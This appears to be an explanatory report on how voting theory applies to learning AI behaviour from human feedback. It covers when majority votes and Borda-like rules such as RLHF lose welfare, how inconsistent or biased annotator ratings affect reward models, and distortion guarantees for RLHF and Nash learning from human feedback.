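Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer A to B by 1 point, and 40 per cent prefer B to A by 3 points. If each person's less preferred option is worth 0 to her, A provides 0.6 points per person on average and B provides 1.2. The median difference favours A but the mean favours B, so a majority vote picks the worse option. A random group of 11 people would choose A about 75 per cent of the time, a group of 101 about 98 per cent of the time, and a group of 1,001 almost always.

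The larger the majority, the more strongly the minority must care for the vote to pick the wrong option. In a 60–40 vote, the majority's choice maximizes total utility unless the minority cares more than 1.5 times as much on average. The threshold is 9 times in a 90–10 vote, but only about 1.04 times in a 51–49 vote. A narrow majority is therefore much weaker evidence about welfare than a lopsided one. Pivato's theorem about Condorcet winners allows some connection between what people prefer and how much they care, but his theorem about scoring rules assumes there is none.

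Ballots with more options can reveal some of the missing intensity of preference. Suppose the example has three more options, and the 60 per cent rank all five ABCDE while the 40 per cent rank them BCDEA. A still beats every other option by 60 to 40, so every Condorcet rule elects A. Under Borda, A averages 2.4 points and B averages 3.4, so B wins. The minority ranked three options between B and A, which Borda treats as a sign of strong preference.

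This correction is fragile because it depends on which other options are on the list. If the developer removes C, D and E, Borda elects A. To the extent that an RLHF reward model acts as the Borda rule, whether it favours A or B can also depend on which other responses annotators saw.

### Is the assumption mild?

Pivato describes the agreement of mean and median as "a mild assumption". Manski (2024) disputes this in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*. He argues that without some restriction on how utilities are distributed, a vote between two policies gives no information about which produces more welfare.

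He then works out what a planner could learn with a little more evidence. Policy A is already in force, and the planner has measured everyone's utility under it on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone votes on whether to replace it with B. A person's utility under B must lie between their utility under A and 1 if they vote for B, and between 0 and their utility under A if they vote against it. Averaging these limits across voters gives a range for B's welfare. The range always includes A's welfare, so the planner still can't tell which policy is better.

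A planner who has to choose anyway could minimise the greatest possible regret, meaning the welfare lost if the choice is wrong. Manski shows that this planner should adopt B if its share of the vote exceeds A's average welfare, rather than one half. If A already gives people an average welfare of 0.8, B needs more than 80 per cent of the vote.

This rule sometimes protects an intense minority. Dividing the utilities in the 60–40 example by 3 puts them on Manski's scale. A is then worth 1/3 to the majority and 0 to the minority, an average of 0.2. B gets 40 per cent of the vote, so the planner correctly adopts it. But if both policies were worth 2/3 more to everyone in the majority, A's average would be 0.6 and the planner would keep A. Nobody's preference would have changed in direction or strength, and B would still be better by the same amount.

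Pivato had anticipated part of the objection. He grants that the assumption may look "heroic", but gives examples of random processes that satisfy it. He says that whether a real society satisfies it is an empirical question. He suggests first estimating the utilities of a representative sample, for instance from what people would pay, and using a Condorcet rule only if the means and medians agree. This is sensible, but in suggesting it he concedes much of Manski's point, since no one can tell from the votes alone whether the assumption holds. The assumption is plausible when people on both sides have similar stakes, but doubtful in cases like Ruth's.

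Voluntary participation may help votes reflect how much people have at stake. Manski quotes the legal scholar John Hart Ely, who argued in 1977 that people with little at stake are less likely to vote. If half the majority in the 60–40 example stayed home and the whole minority voted, B would win by 40 to 30. Feedback buttons are voluntary too, although people may also click them for reasons unrelated to what they have at stake.

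### The best rule on average

Pivato's theorems concern large populations, but other researchers have looked for the rule with the highest expected welfare in a group of any size. If people's utilities are independent of one another and their distribution is symmetric across options, an option's expected welfare given the ballots is the sum of its expected utilities to each person, given where she ranks it. This sum equals the option's total under order-statistic points, so no rule that uses only rankings can do better on average than choosing the option with the highest total.

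Versions of this result differ mainly in their assumptions. Boutilier and colleagues report that Robert Weber, in unpublished work from the 1970s, showed that Borda was the best scoring rule in large groups if utilities are independent and uniform, using a somewhat different measure of success. Apesteguia and colleagues allowed other distributions but still required each person's utilities for different options to be independent. Boutilier and colleagues dropped that requirement and proved that a scoring rule is best among all possible rules, for any number of people. When utilities are independent and uniform, a person's m utilities divide the range into m + 1 gaps of equal expected length, so the points rise in equal steps and the best rule is exactly Borda.

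The best rule can still miss some of the available welfare. A useful measure is the average share a rule achieves of the welfare gain from picking the best option instead of a random one. In a large group with independent uniform utilities, this share equals the correlation between the points a person gives the options and her utilities for them, measured from her own average. With m options, the share is √(m/(m + 1)) for Borda and √(3m)/(m + 1) for plurality. With seven options, that is 94 per cent for Borda and 57 per cent for plurality, which does worse because each ballot names only one option.

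Treating all options alike also makes every ranking equally likely, which Boutilier and colleagues consider unrealistic, so they propose learning the points from a sample of people whose utilities are known. They tested this with ratings of eight jokes by 50,699 people, treating the ratings as utilities. They learned a scoring rule from 100 groups of 100 people, then applied it to 406 other groups. On average, the best joke had less than 1.009 times the welfare of the one chosen by the learned rule. Borda did slightly better than the learned rule, which had fitted some of the noise in its training groups. Giving one point to each of a person's top three jokes did slightly worse than both, with an average ratio of 1.0113.

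Ratios this close to 1 are easier to achieve than they seem. If 100 people have independent uniform utilities for eight options, even a random choice has a typical ratio of only about 1.08, because the options' total utilities are so similar. The joke experiment is encouraging for Borda, but it provides little evidence about decisions in which some people have far more at stake than others.

Binomial voting is a newer scoring rule for a developer who doesn't know how utilities are distributed. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) describes it as approximately maximising total welfare. With m options, a person's kth favourite earns the sum of the binomial coefficients "m choose j" for j from k to m. For seven options, the points are 127, 120, 99, 64, 29, 8 and 1. These are proportional to the chance that the kth favourite's utility is above the median of the distribution, which happens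 exactly when at least k of the person's m independently drawn utilities are above it. That chance is the same for every continuous distribution. The biggest steps between scores are in the middle of the ranking, whereas the scores for normally distributed utilities have their biggest steps at the ends.

Armstrong and Mattei also look for the best points under other measures of welfare, using the power mean, which raises each utility u to a power θ, averages the results and takes the θth root. Setting θ to 1 gives average welfare, letting it approach 0 gives Nash welfare, and making it very negative gives the utility of the worst-off person. For any finite θ and a large group, the best rule is again a scoring rule. Its points are the expected values of (u^θ − 1)/θ at each rank, or of the logarithm of u for Nash welfare.

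For example, with three options whose utilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the middle option's score is halfway between the bottom and top scores for average welfare, but two thirds of the way up for Nash welfare. The logarithms in Nash welfare magnify differences between low utilities, so avoiding last place matters more. If utilities stay above some positive minimum, the points approach those of the veto rule as θ falls further. The veto rule gives one point to every option except the one ranked last. A developer who changes the welfare standard should therefore change the points as well, even if the ballots are the same.

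These formulas assume that voters are independent, which Armstrong and Mattei admit is unrealistic. In their simulations with 100 voters and 20 options, they also placed voters and options at random locations in a space and let utility fall with distance. The best points for each rank that they found were often very different from those the formulas gave. When the space was a cube, Borda did almost as well as the best they found.

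### Rankings that contain mistakes

The rankings so far have correctly shown each person's order of preference, but an AI system may have to work with predicted rankings. In virtual democracy, a developer trains a model of each person's preferences, uses it to predict how that person would rank the options in a new decision, and applies a voting rule to the predictions. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the use of this approach with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that decides which organisation gets each food donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each answered about 100 questions comparing two possible recipients. The resulting models predicted about 90 per cent of comparisons correctly.

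Kahng and colleagues wanted a rule that would give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones. They represented prediction errors with the Mallows model, in which a ranking's probability is multiplied by a number φ for every pair of options it puts in the wrong order. A φ close to 0 means predictions are nearly perfect, and a φ of 1 makes every ranking equally likely. Unlike most uses of the model, theirs gives each person their own true ranking.

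Borda is provably robust to this noise. If the average Borda scores of two options are far enough apart, the chance that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of people grows. The gap needed depends on how accurate the predictions are. Rules based on pairwise majorities provably lack this robustness. For any φ between 0 and 1 and any number of options from three up, there are populations with clear majorities in which these rules will very probably put some pair in the wrong order.

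The five-option example above shows why. With φ = 0.5, the model orders neighbouring options correctly two thirds of the time, and orders the first and last options correctly 89 per cent of the time. The 60 per cent who prefer A to B rank them next to each other, so the model reverses a third of these preferences. The 40 per cent who prefer B rank it first and A last, so the model reverses about a tenth of those preferences. About 44 per cent of the predicted rankings therefore put A above B, and in a large population A almost certainly loses its majority.

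Borda is much less sensitive to this imbalance. The five positions on a person's true ranking now earn an average of 3.16, 2.60, 2.00, 1.40 and 0.84 points, instead of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The gaps between positions are smaller but still nearly equal, so the totals move closer together and mostly stay in order. B's lead over A shrinks from 1 point per person to about 0.6. Because the gaps aren't exactly equal, two options with very close scores could still change places.

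In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, Kahng and colleagues found no reversals for φ up to 0.3 when the voters' true rankings were similar. With noisier predictions, the chance of a reversal fell quickly as the gap in Borda scores grew. The food-rescue system uses Borda partly because its results are easy to explain to the people involved.

Kahng and colleagues test a rule's robustness by comparing its result with the one it would give on the true rankings, not with total welfare, so a robust rule isn't necessarily accurate. If the minority in the five-option example cares three times as much about the choice between A and B, the errors raise total welfare by switching the majority's decision from A to B. The proof for Borda also requires errors to be independent across people. In a system like the food-rescue one, every personal model uses the same seven features of a donation decision,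 so leaving out something that matters to everyone could bias all the predictions in the same direction.

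## Are the errors in real human feedback the kind that averaging removes?

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that each person's error is independent of everyone else's and has a mean of zero. RLHF relies on a similar assumption. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method as inferring one hidden reward from noisy comparisons. Researchers have recently begun to check how well this description fits the people who supply the data, often by asking them the same question twice.

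### Asking the same question twice

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, participants almost always repeated their answer when one patient had a clearly stronger claim. On the three questions that divided the group, they departed from their own usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time. Haste doesn't seem to be the reason, because the unusual answers took longer than the usual ones. Participants were least consistent when their other answers implied they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

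Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some of these changes may not be noise. Many participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. If someone has changed her mind, an average of her old and new answers may describe neither view.

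There is less evidence about judgements of AI responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 per cent). They were more consistent when they had first called one response much better (74 per cent) than when they had called it slightly better (59 per cent).

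In a simple model, each person leans towards one response and expresses that leaning with probability q, independently each time. Two answers from the same person then match with probability q² + (1 − q)². A match rate of 68 per cent therefore implies a q of 0.8, so one answer in five goes against the person's own leaning. If these errors are equally common on both sides, a 60–40 split appears in the data as 56–44. The majority keeps its lead, but the developer needs about 2.8 times as many people to detect it. For slight preferences, q is about 0.71 and the developer needs about six times as many.

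This instability mostly fits the standard Bradley-Terry model, which implies that people will be least consistent when two options are close. All three studies found that pattern. The instability is a reason to ask more people, but it doesn't show that their average answer is wrong.

### Errors that lean one way

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the ratings used in RLHF don't reflect real preferences. They analysed the datasets PRISM, in which people score replies from various chatbots, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared the scores that the same annotator gave to pairs of very similar items, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms. One person scored the same reply to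 "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version.

Part of the inconsistency is legitimate, because some of the PluriHarms pairs differed in substance. But even on the pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 29 per cent of the scores were more than 15 points apart.

They then examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given very different scores to the same reply to the same prompt. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the annotator had no real opinion. The term comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question, asked at different times, were only weakly related. In another 14 cases, the annotator seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot. One person rated a neutral answer about whether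 Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These labels depend on the researchers' own view of what someone could plausibly care about.

Errors of this size are not a serious problem if they are random. When two ratings of the same thing have independent errors, the average squared gap between them is twice the variance of one error. The gaps in PluriHarms therefore imply an error standard deviation of about 19 points, or somewhat less after removing the real differences between prompts. Converting the 19 points to Pivato's 18-point scale and using the result in his two-option example raises the number of people required from 600,000 to about 740,000.

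Averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction, so such an error can do more damage than a much larger random one. With only about 40 people, a random error of 19 points does no more damage to the average than a shared error of 3 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of a consistent direction using a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme and calculated how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected among the same number of prompts drawn at random from all those the annotator had rated. A ratio near 1 means that a prompt's theme does little to predict the annotator's score. Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the others.

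According to the paper, removing highly inconsistent annotators shifts mean ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Both figures seem too high. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves of the annotators, so dropping one half moves the average by only about 6.6 points. The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and labelled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 labels, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Together these make 28 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, so the 18.6 per cent appears to combine the two counts. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators would change about 11 per cent of the labels, which is still enough to matter for a safety classifier.

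The people removed may not have been making errors. Suppose one annotator thinks violent fiction is harmless but instructions for violence are dangerous, and another condemns both. The first annotator's scores vary more within the theme of violence, so she scores as less consistent on this measure, although she may be applying a clear principle. Filtering could therefore remove a considered, permissive view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve reward models.

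### Swapped choices and corrupted labels

Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their answer in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained some of their choices on a separate page. On four of the 20 trials, that page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had selected it. Participants did not point out the swap in 91 per cent of these 200 trials (95 per cent confidence interval 86 to 94 per cent). Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it in choices between photographs of faces.

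The 91 per cent is not an error rate for feedback data, because an ordinary annotation platform records the original click. Many participants also remembered more than they reported. In 34.5 per cent of trials, the explanation matched the response they had originally chosen, even though they didn't mention the swap. In only 21 per cent, the explanation clearly justified the response they had rejected. Most of the other explanations were too vague to match with either response. The experiment still suggests that asking annotators to justify or confirm their choices is a poor way to catch mistakes.

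Wu also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. He swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of training pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, and trained a smaller and a larger model on the result. On unaltered test data, the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16 per cent of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model ranks as the annotators did, changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent.

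In this respect, averaging worked in the experiment roughly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for random errors. If 90 per cent of people prefer one response, the fitted gap is about 2.2. Swapping 16 per cent of the labels reduces the recorded share to 77 per cent and the gap to about 1.2, but the same response stays ahead. A developer can partly compensate for smaller gaps by weakening the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point.

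Two other results are more worrying. With 10 per cent of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 11 per cent of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Accuracy barely changed because the new mistakes and new successes almost cancelled out, so a developer who watches only accuracy would miss most of the change. The random label errors also produced a consistent bias, because the models relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29 with 30 per cent of labels swapped.

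When Wu reversed the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the smaller model changed its ranking of 40 per cent of test pairs. Reversing a random 30 per cent changed about 20 per cent, and reversing the pairs with the largest gaps changed 23 per cent. Wu connects this to the finding that people are least reliable on close calls. But an annotator who can't decide gets a close call wrong at most about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every one. The result is therefore better evidence of what happens when annotators make a consistent error on close calls, such as always choosing the more confident of two similar answers, than when they are undecided.

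### Disagreement is not all error

People can also disagree because they want different things. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for unwanted variation, such as that caused by lapses of attention or unclear instructions, and treats disagreement from personal beliefs as signal. A developer who wants to maximise total welfare has to measure differences in what people want.

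In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. Setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. They read a sample of these disagreements and found that different tastes in length played a part in 38 and 44 per cent of cases, and ambiguous prompts in about a fifth. Mistakes in a response, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously, played a part in only 14 and 24 per cent.

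Published agreement figures can hide these differences. A common measure, weighted kappa, is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly, and it counts larger disagreements more heavily. Zhang and colleagues calculated values of 0.27 and 0.39 using every annotation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.89 for a newer dataset, but only after keeping the three annotations that agreed most on each pair and dropping pairs where even those three were far apart. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness in an earlier dataset rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after similar filtering and extra quality checks. Discarding outlying annotations raises agreement whether the people who made them were careless or, like Ruth, had different needs.

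Repeating questions to the same person separates inconsistency from disagreement better, because when she contradicts herself, the difference can't be between people. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a model to each participant's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of possible patient pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73 per cent. Models fitted to a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89 per cent, because each session had so few answers. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good part of the apparent disagreement in this study was instability within each person.

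There is much less evidence on whether people's errors are independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions shift many annotators' judgements in the same way. Wang and colleagues' data contain a possible example. Annotators managed by one company usually called a response "better", while those at another more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its staff to give stronger judgements, although the second company's prompts may also have been easier. Even a weak correlation of this kind limits how much error a larger sample can remove.

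### What better measurement can fix

Developers can reduce some of these biases through the way they collect feedback. If annotators tend to favour whichever response they see first, for example, showing responses in random order keeps that tendency from consistently helping either response. Wang and colleagues, who recruited specialists and collected three to five judgements per pair, found that the average preference for the first or second position was almost exactly zero on a scale from −3 to 3. That is good evidence about position bias, but not about a preference for long or flattering answers, which random order can't remove.

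Repeating questions is also fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. If a person's answer matches their leaning 80 per cent of the time, the majority of three independent answers will match it about 90 per cent of the time. Spending the money on new people is usually better for estimating a population average, but a few repeats show the developer how much of the variation is noise. Repeats can't reveal a consistent misunderstanding, because an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer the same way each time.

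A third approach is to model the annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. These models were better at telling pairs of responses that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, scoring 0.16 higher on a standard measure that runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. This helps a developer see where people disagree, but not who is mistaken. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer models could give each annotator a separate error rate, but doubt that one model of noise can cover both people with no opinion and people swayed by wording. They also found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance.

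The right correction also depends on why answers change. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving more weight to recent answers when people have changed their minds, and using methods that tolerate random errors when they haven't. Choices alone often don't show which has happened, so they recommend asking people for their reasons. Wu's experiment suggests that those reasons may be unreliable too.

### What a required number of people now means

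When people are undecided between close options, the assumption that their errors are random holds up fairly well, and the formulas remain useful once the developer measures how often people contradict themselves and increases the sample to match. The assumption that errors have no consistent direction has much less support. Ghafouri and colleagues' results are consistent with a substantial bias, though they don't prove one. Independence between annotators remains largely untested.

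A required population size is therefore the number of people needed to find out what a much larger group would say if asked the same way. It guarantees welfare within δ of the best only if that larger group would be right on average. If the reports overrate one option relative to another by up to b, the possible shortfall becomes δ + b. In Pivato's example, δ is about 1.1 points out of 100, so a 3-point bias between two options would be nearly three times δ.

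Detecting such a bias takes evidence other than ratings. A developer choosing between direct medical answers and referral could randomly assign users to the two policies and later compare how each group fared. A few thousand cases might be enough to reveal an error that averaging millions of ratings would not remove.

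## How much welfare is lost when an AI learns from comparisons made by people who disagree?

Even with unbiased data and unlimited comparisons, a developer may choose badly, because a comparison shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly. Distortion measures how bad the choice can be, and it depends heavily on how people turn their utilities into answers.

### When everyone ranks without error

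The classical results assume that everyone ranks all m options without mistakes, and that each person's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1, so that nobody counts for more than anyone else. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, half the population ranks A first, the other half ranks B first, and the rule picks A. These rankings fit a population in which B's supporters value B at 1 and everything else at 0, while A's supporters value every option at 1/m. B then has m + 1 times as much welfare as A, or 8 times as much with seven options.

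The loss can be larger when support is scattered. Suppose six of the seven options are each ranked first by a sixth of people, and everyone ranks the seventh, Z, second. Picking Z is risky because people may care only about their favourites, which would make Z worthless. But if the rule picks one of the six favourites, that option's supporters may value all seven options equally, while everyone else may value Z and their own favourite at 1/2 each. Z would then provide 18.5 times as much welfare as the winner.

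*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) reports that, in general, the distortion of a deterministic rule with m options grows at least in proportion to m². Plurality achieves this rate because at least 1/m of voters rank its winner first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more. Borda's distortion is unbounded. If half the population ranks four options ABCD and the other half ranks them DBCA, Borda elects B, which could be worthless to everybody.

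Choosing by lottery reduces the worst-case loss to a factor of about √m, where m is the number of options. To show that no lottery can do much better, Boutilier and colleagues divide the population into √m equal groups, each with a different favourite. With 100 options there are ten groups, so any lottery must give at least one of the ten favourites a probability of 10 per cent or less. Suppose this option's supporters value no other option, and everyone else is indifferent among all 100. The option is then worth 0.109 per person, but the lottery yields at most 0.019, which is 5.7 times less.

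Boutilier and colleagues also found a lottery that nearly matches this limit. A simpler version, which does slightly worse, draws an option uniformly at random half the time. Otherwise it draws one with probability proportional to its score, where a person's kth choice earns 1/k points. Nobody's kth choice can be worth more than 1/k to her, since the options she ranks above it are worth at least as much and her values for all the options add up to 1.

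For a chatbot with 10^470 possible replies, even a guarantee of order √m is useless. More useful guarantees require some information about how strongly people prefer one reply to another.

### Why RLHF amounts to a Borda count

Borda's poor record in the classical model matters because RLHF is a form of Borda under idealised conditions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) for a single Bradley-Terry reward fitted to comparisons from many people. In this setting, a response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. If everyone ranks all the responses without error, this score orders the responses the same way as ordinary Borda points.

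The proof is short. Once the developer has found the best fit, no small change to any one reward can improve it, which requires that for every response y

Borda score of y = average over opponents z of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the result to RLHF.

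Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of the students who give feedback come from high-income families and slightly prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users a little and hurts poorer students a lot. If the students had reported accurate utilities on a common scale, a least-squares fit would have estimated each reply's average utility, which takes full account of how much more the grant information matters to poorer students.

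The equivalence requires plentiful data and a reward model that can give each response any reward. Real reward models score all responses with the same parameters, so changing one reward changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Luise Ge and colleagues showing that when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, the model can rank response A above response B even if every annotator prefers B, which Borda never does. Some developers also replace the annotators' answers on each pair with a single majority label before fitting the model. This gives the Copeland rule, which picks the option that wins the most pairwise majority votes.

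### How inconsistent answers reveal intensity

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, dropped the assumption that people never make mistakes. In their model, each person has her own utilities between 0 and 1, and these need not add up to anything in particular. Her answers follow her own Bradley-Terry model:

P(she prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u(x) − u(y)))

A larger β means more consistent answers. At β = 5, a person comparing the best possible option with the worst chooses the worst about 0.7 per cent of the time. If she values two options about equally, she chooses almost at random.

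This randomness helps the developer, because people with weak preferences contradict themselves more often, so their answers partly cancel out. In the city with equal numbers of people like Ruth, Tom and Ines, answering medical questions directly is the better policy, but it wins only 33 per cent of comparisons if nobody makes mistakes. With true utilities divided by 10 to fit the scale, its share rises as the noise increases, to 41 per cent at β = 10, 49.7 per cent at β = 5 and 51.2 per cent at β = 4. The noise affects Ruth's answers less because her preference is stronger than those of the other two.

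The comparisons still undercount people with strong preferences because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows. At β = 5, a gap of 0.01 raises the chance of choosing the better option 1.25 percentage points above one half. A gap of 1 raises it by 49.3 points, only 39 times as much, although the preference is 100 times as strong. Average win rates would reveal differences in welfare exactly if the chance of choosing an option rose linearly with the utility gap.

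Gölz and colleagues limit the damage by placing the curve between two straight lines. The curve is steepest where the utility gap is 0, and its slope there is β/4. A line from that point to the curve's value at a gap of 1 has the lower slope

h = 1/(1 + e^−β) − 1/2

When a person prefers x to y, her chance of choosing x exceeds one half by at most β/4 times the gap. When she prefers y, her chance of choosing x falls below one half by at least h times the gap. Averaging over the population gives

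P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)W(x) − hW(y)

If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the left-hand side is not negative. The welfare of y is then at most F times the welfare of x, where

F = (β/4)/h = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

At β = 5, F is about 2.5. The bound holds for any mixture of preferences in the population, and it doesn't depend on the number of options.

### A loss that more data cannot remove

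Gölz and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a factor below F if each person answers only one comparison, even with an unlimited number of people. In their construction, a small minority values one option at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values that option at 0 and each of the others at a tiny amount.

If β = 5, the tiny amount is 0.01 and the minority is 2.47 per cent of the population, the special option wins exactly half of its comparisons with each of the others, because the few people who love it choose it almost every time and the rest choose nearly at random. The other options are identical, so comparisons between them also split evenly. The special option is worth 0.0247 per person and each of the others 0.0098, a ratio of 2.5.

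Every pair splits 50–50, so the data would look the same if any other option were the special one. With many options, any method the developer uses is therefore unlikely to pick the special one under at least one labelling. Shrinking the tiny amount brings the ratio as close to F as desired. If each person gives several answers, a method could look for patterns within each person's answers, but the same limit still applies to Borda and many other familiar rules.

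This limit gets worse as people answer more consistently. F is 1.08 at β = 1 and 5.0 at β = 10, and it grows without bound as β rises, because perfectly consistent answers don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Careless annotators aren't desirable either, because a small β puts all win rates close to one half, and the developer then needs many more answers to tell options apart.

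### Borda's guarantee

The guarantee for Borda applies the same inequality twice. The Borda winner must win at least half of its comparisons with randomly drawn opponents, since the average score is one half. The average opponent can therefore have at most F times the winner's welfare. The truly best option has a Borda score no higher than the winner's. Applying the two straight lines to both scores gives

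W(best) ≤ F × W(winner) + (F − 1) × W(average opponent)

Replacing the last term with its limit, (F − 1) × F × W(winner), makes the total F² × W(winner). At β = 5, F² is about 6.4.

Alipour and Goyal improved this bound for large β. They analysed the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings, and gave every opponent equal weight. They showed that in this setting Borda and Copeland both lose at most a factor of 2F, which is about 5.1 at β = 5, however many options there are. Gölz and colleagues' squared bound is still tighter when β is below about 3.8.

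Gölz and colleagues also constructed populations that show how badly Borda can do. In these populations, nearly all the comparisons involve the same option, or many copies of it. The table combines their formula with the better of the two upper bounds.

| β | Chance of choosing the worst option over the best | F, the best possible guarantee | Borda's distortion is at least | Borda's distortion is at most |
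|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.00 |

This model reverses the classical result on plurality and Borda. Suppose there are 100 options, β = 5, and 2 per cent of people value option W at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 98 per cent value W at 0 and everything else at 1. The majority's first choices split among 99 equally good options, so each gets about 1 per cent of the total. W gets about 1.2 per cent and wins under plurality, although any other option has 49 times as much welfare. Alipour and Goyal show that plurality's distortion can reach roughly half the smaller of m and e^β.

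Random dictatorship can lose a factor close to m in welfare when people are very consistent. This happens if each person's favourite is worthless to nearly everyone else, but everyone likes one other option almost as much as their own favourite. The lottery then nearly always picks an option that few people value.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed as an alternative to RLHF, achieves the best possible guarantee. It uses the win rates, rather than a single reward, as the payoffs of a game between two models. Each model is trained to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. Training aims for an equilibrium, in which neither model can raise its win rate by changing its responses.

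With a fixed list of options, the equilibrium is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery assigns each option a probability of being chosen, such that no other lottery would win more than half of its comparisons against it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability.

No option beats all the others among the 23 voters for whom Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs each produced a different winner. A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. The maximal lottery chooses A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C with probability 1/11. Against A, for instance, the lottery breaks even because B's expected loss of 7/11 of a vote offsets C's expected gain of 7/11. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers approximate the equilibrium for a language model by training the model against versions of itself.

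The welfare guarantee follows from applying the inequality once. The NLHF model wins at least half of its comparisons with any other model, including the one that maximises total welfare. The maximum welfare is therefore at most F times the NLHF model's welfare, or about 2.5 times at β = 5.

Despite its better worst case, NLHF does worse than Borda for some populations. In the earlier five-option example, where the minority cares three times as much about the choice between A and B, NLHF always chooses the Condorcet winner, A, if people answer without error. Borda chooses B, which has twice the welfare.

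### Staying close to a reference model

The results so far leave out the penalty that keeps a trained model close to its starting point, usually called the reference model. Developers measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. Gölz and colleagues set a fixed limit on this distance and compare each method with the best model within it. They show that the usual penalty is equivalent to such a limit.

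NLHF's guarantee of F holds under any reference model and any limit, but RLHF can do exponentially worse as β grows. Gölz and colleagues show this with three kinds of response. The following numbers illustrate their construction at β = 5.

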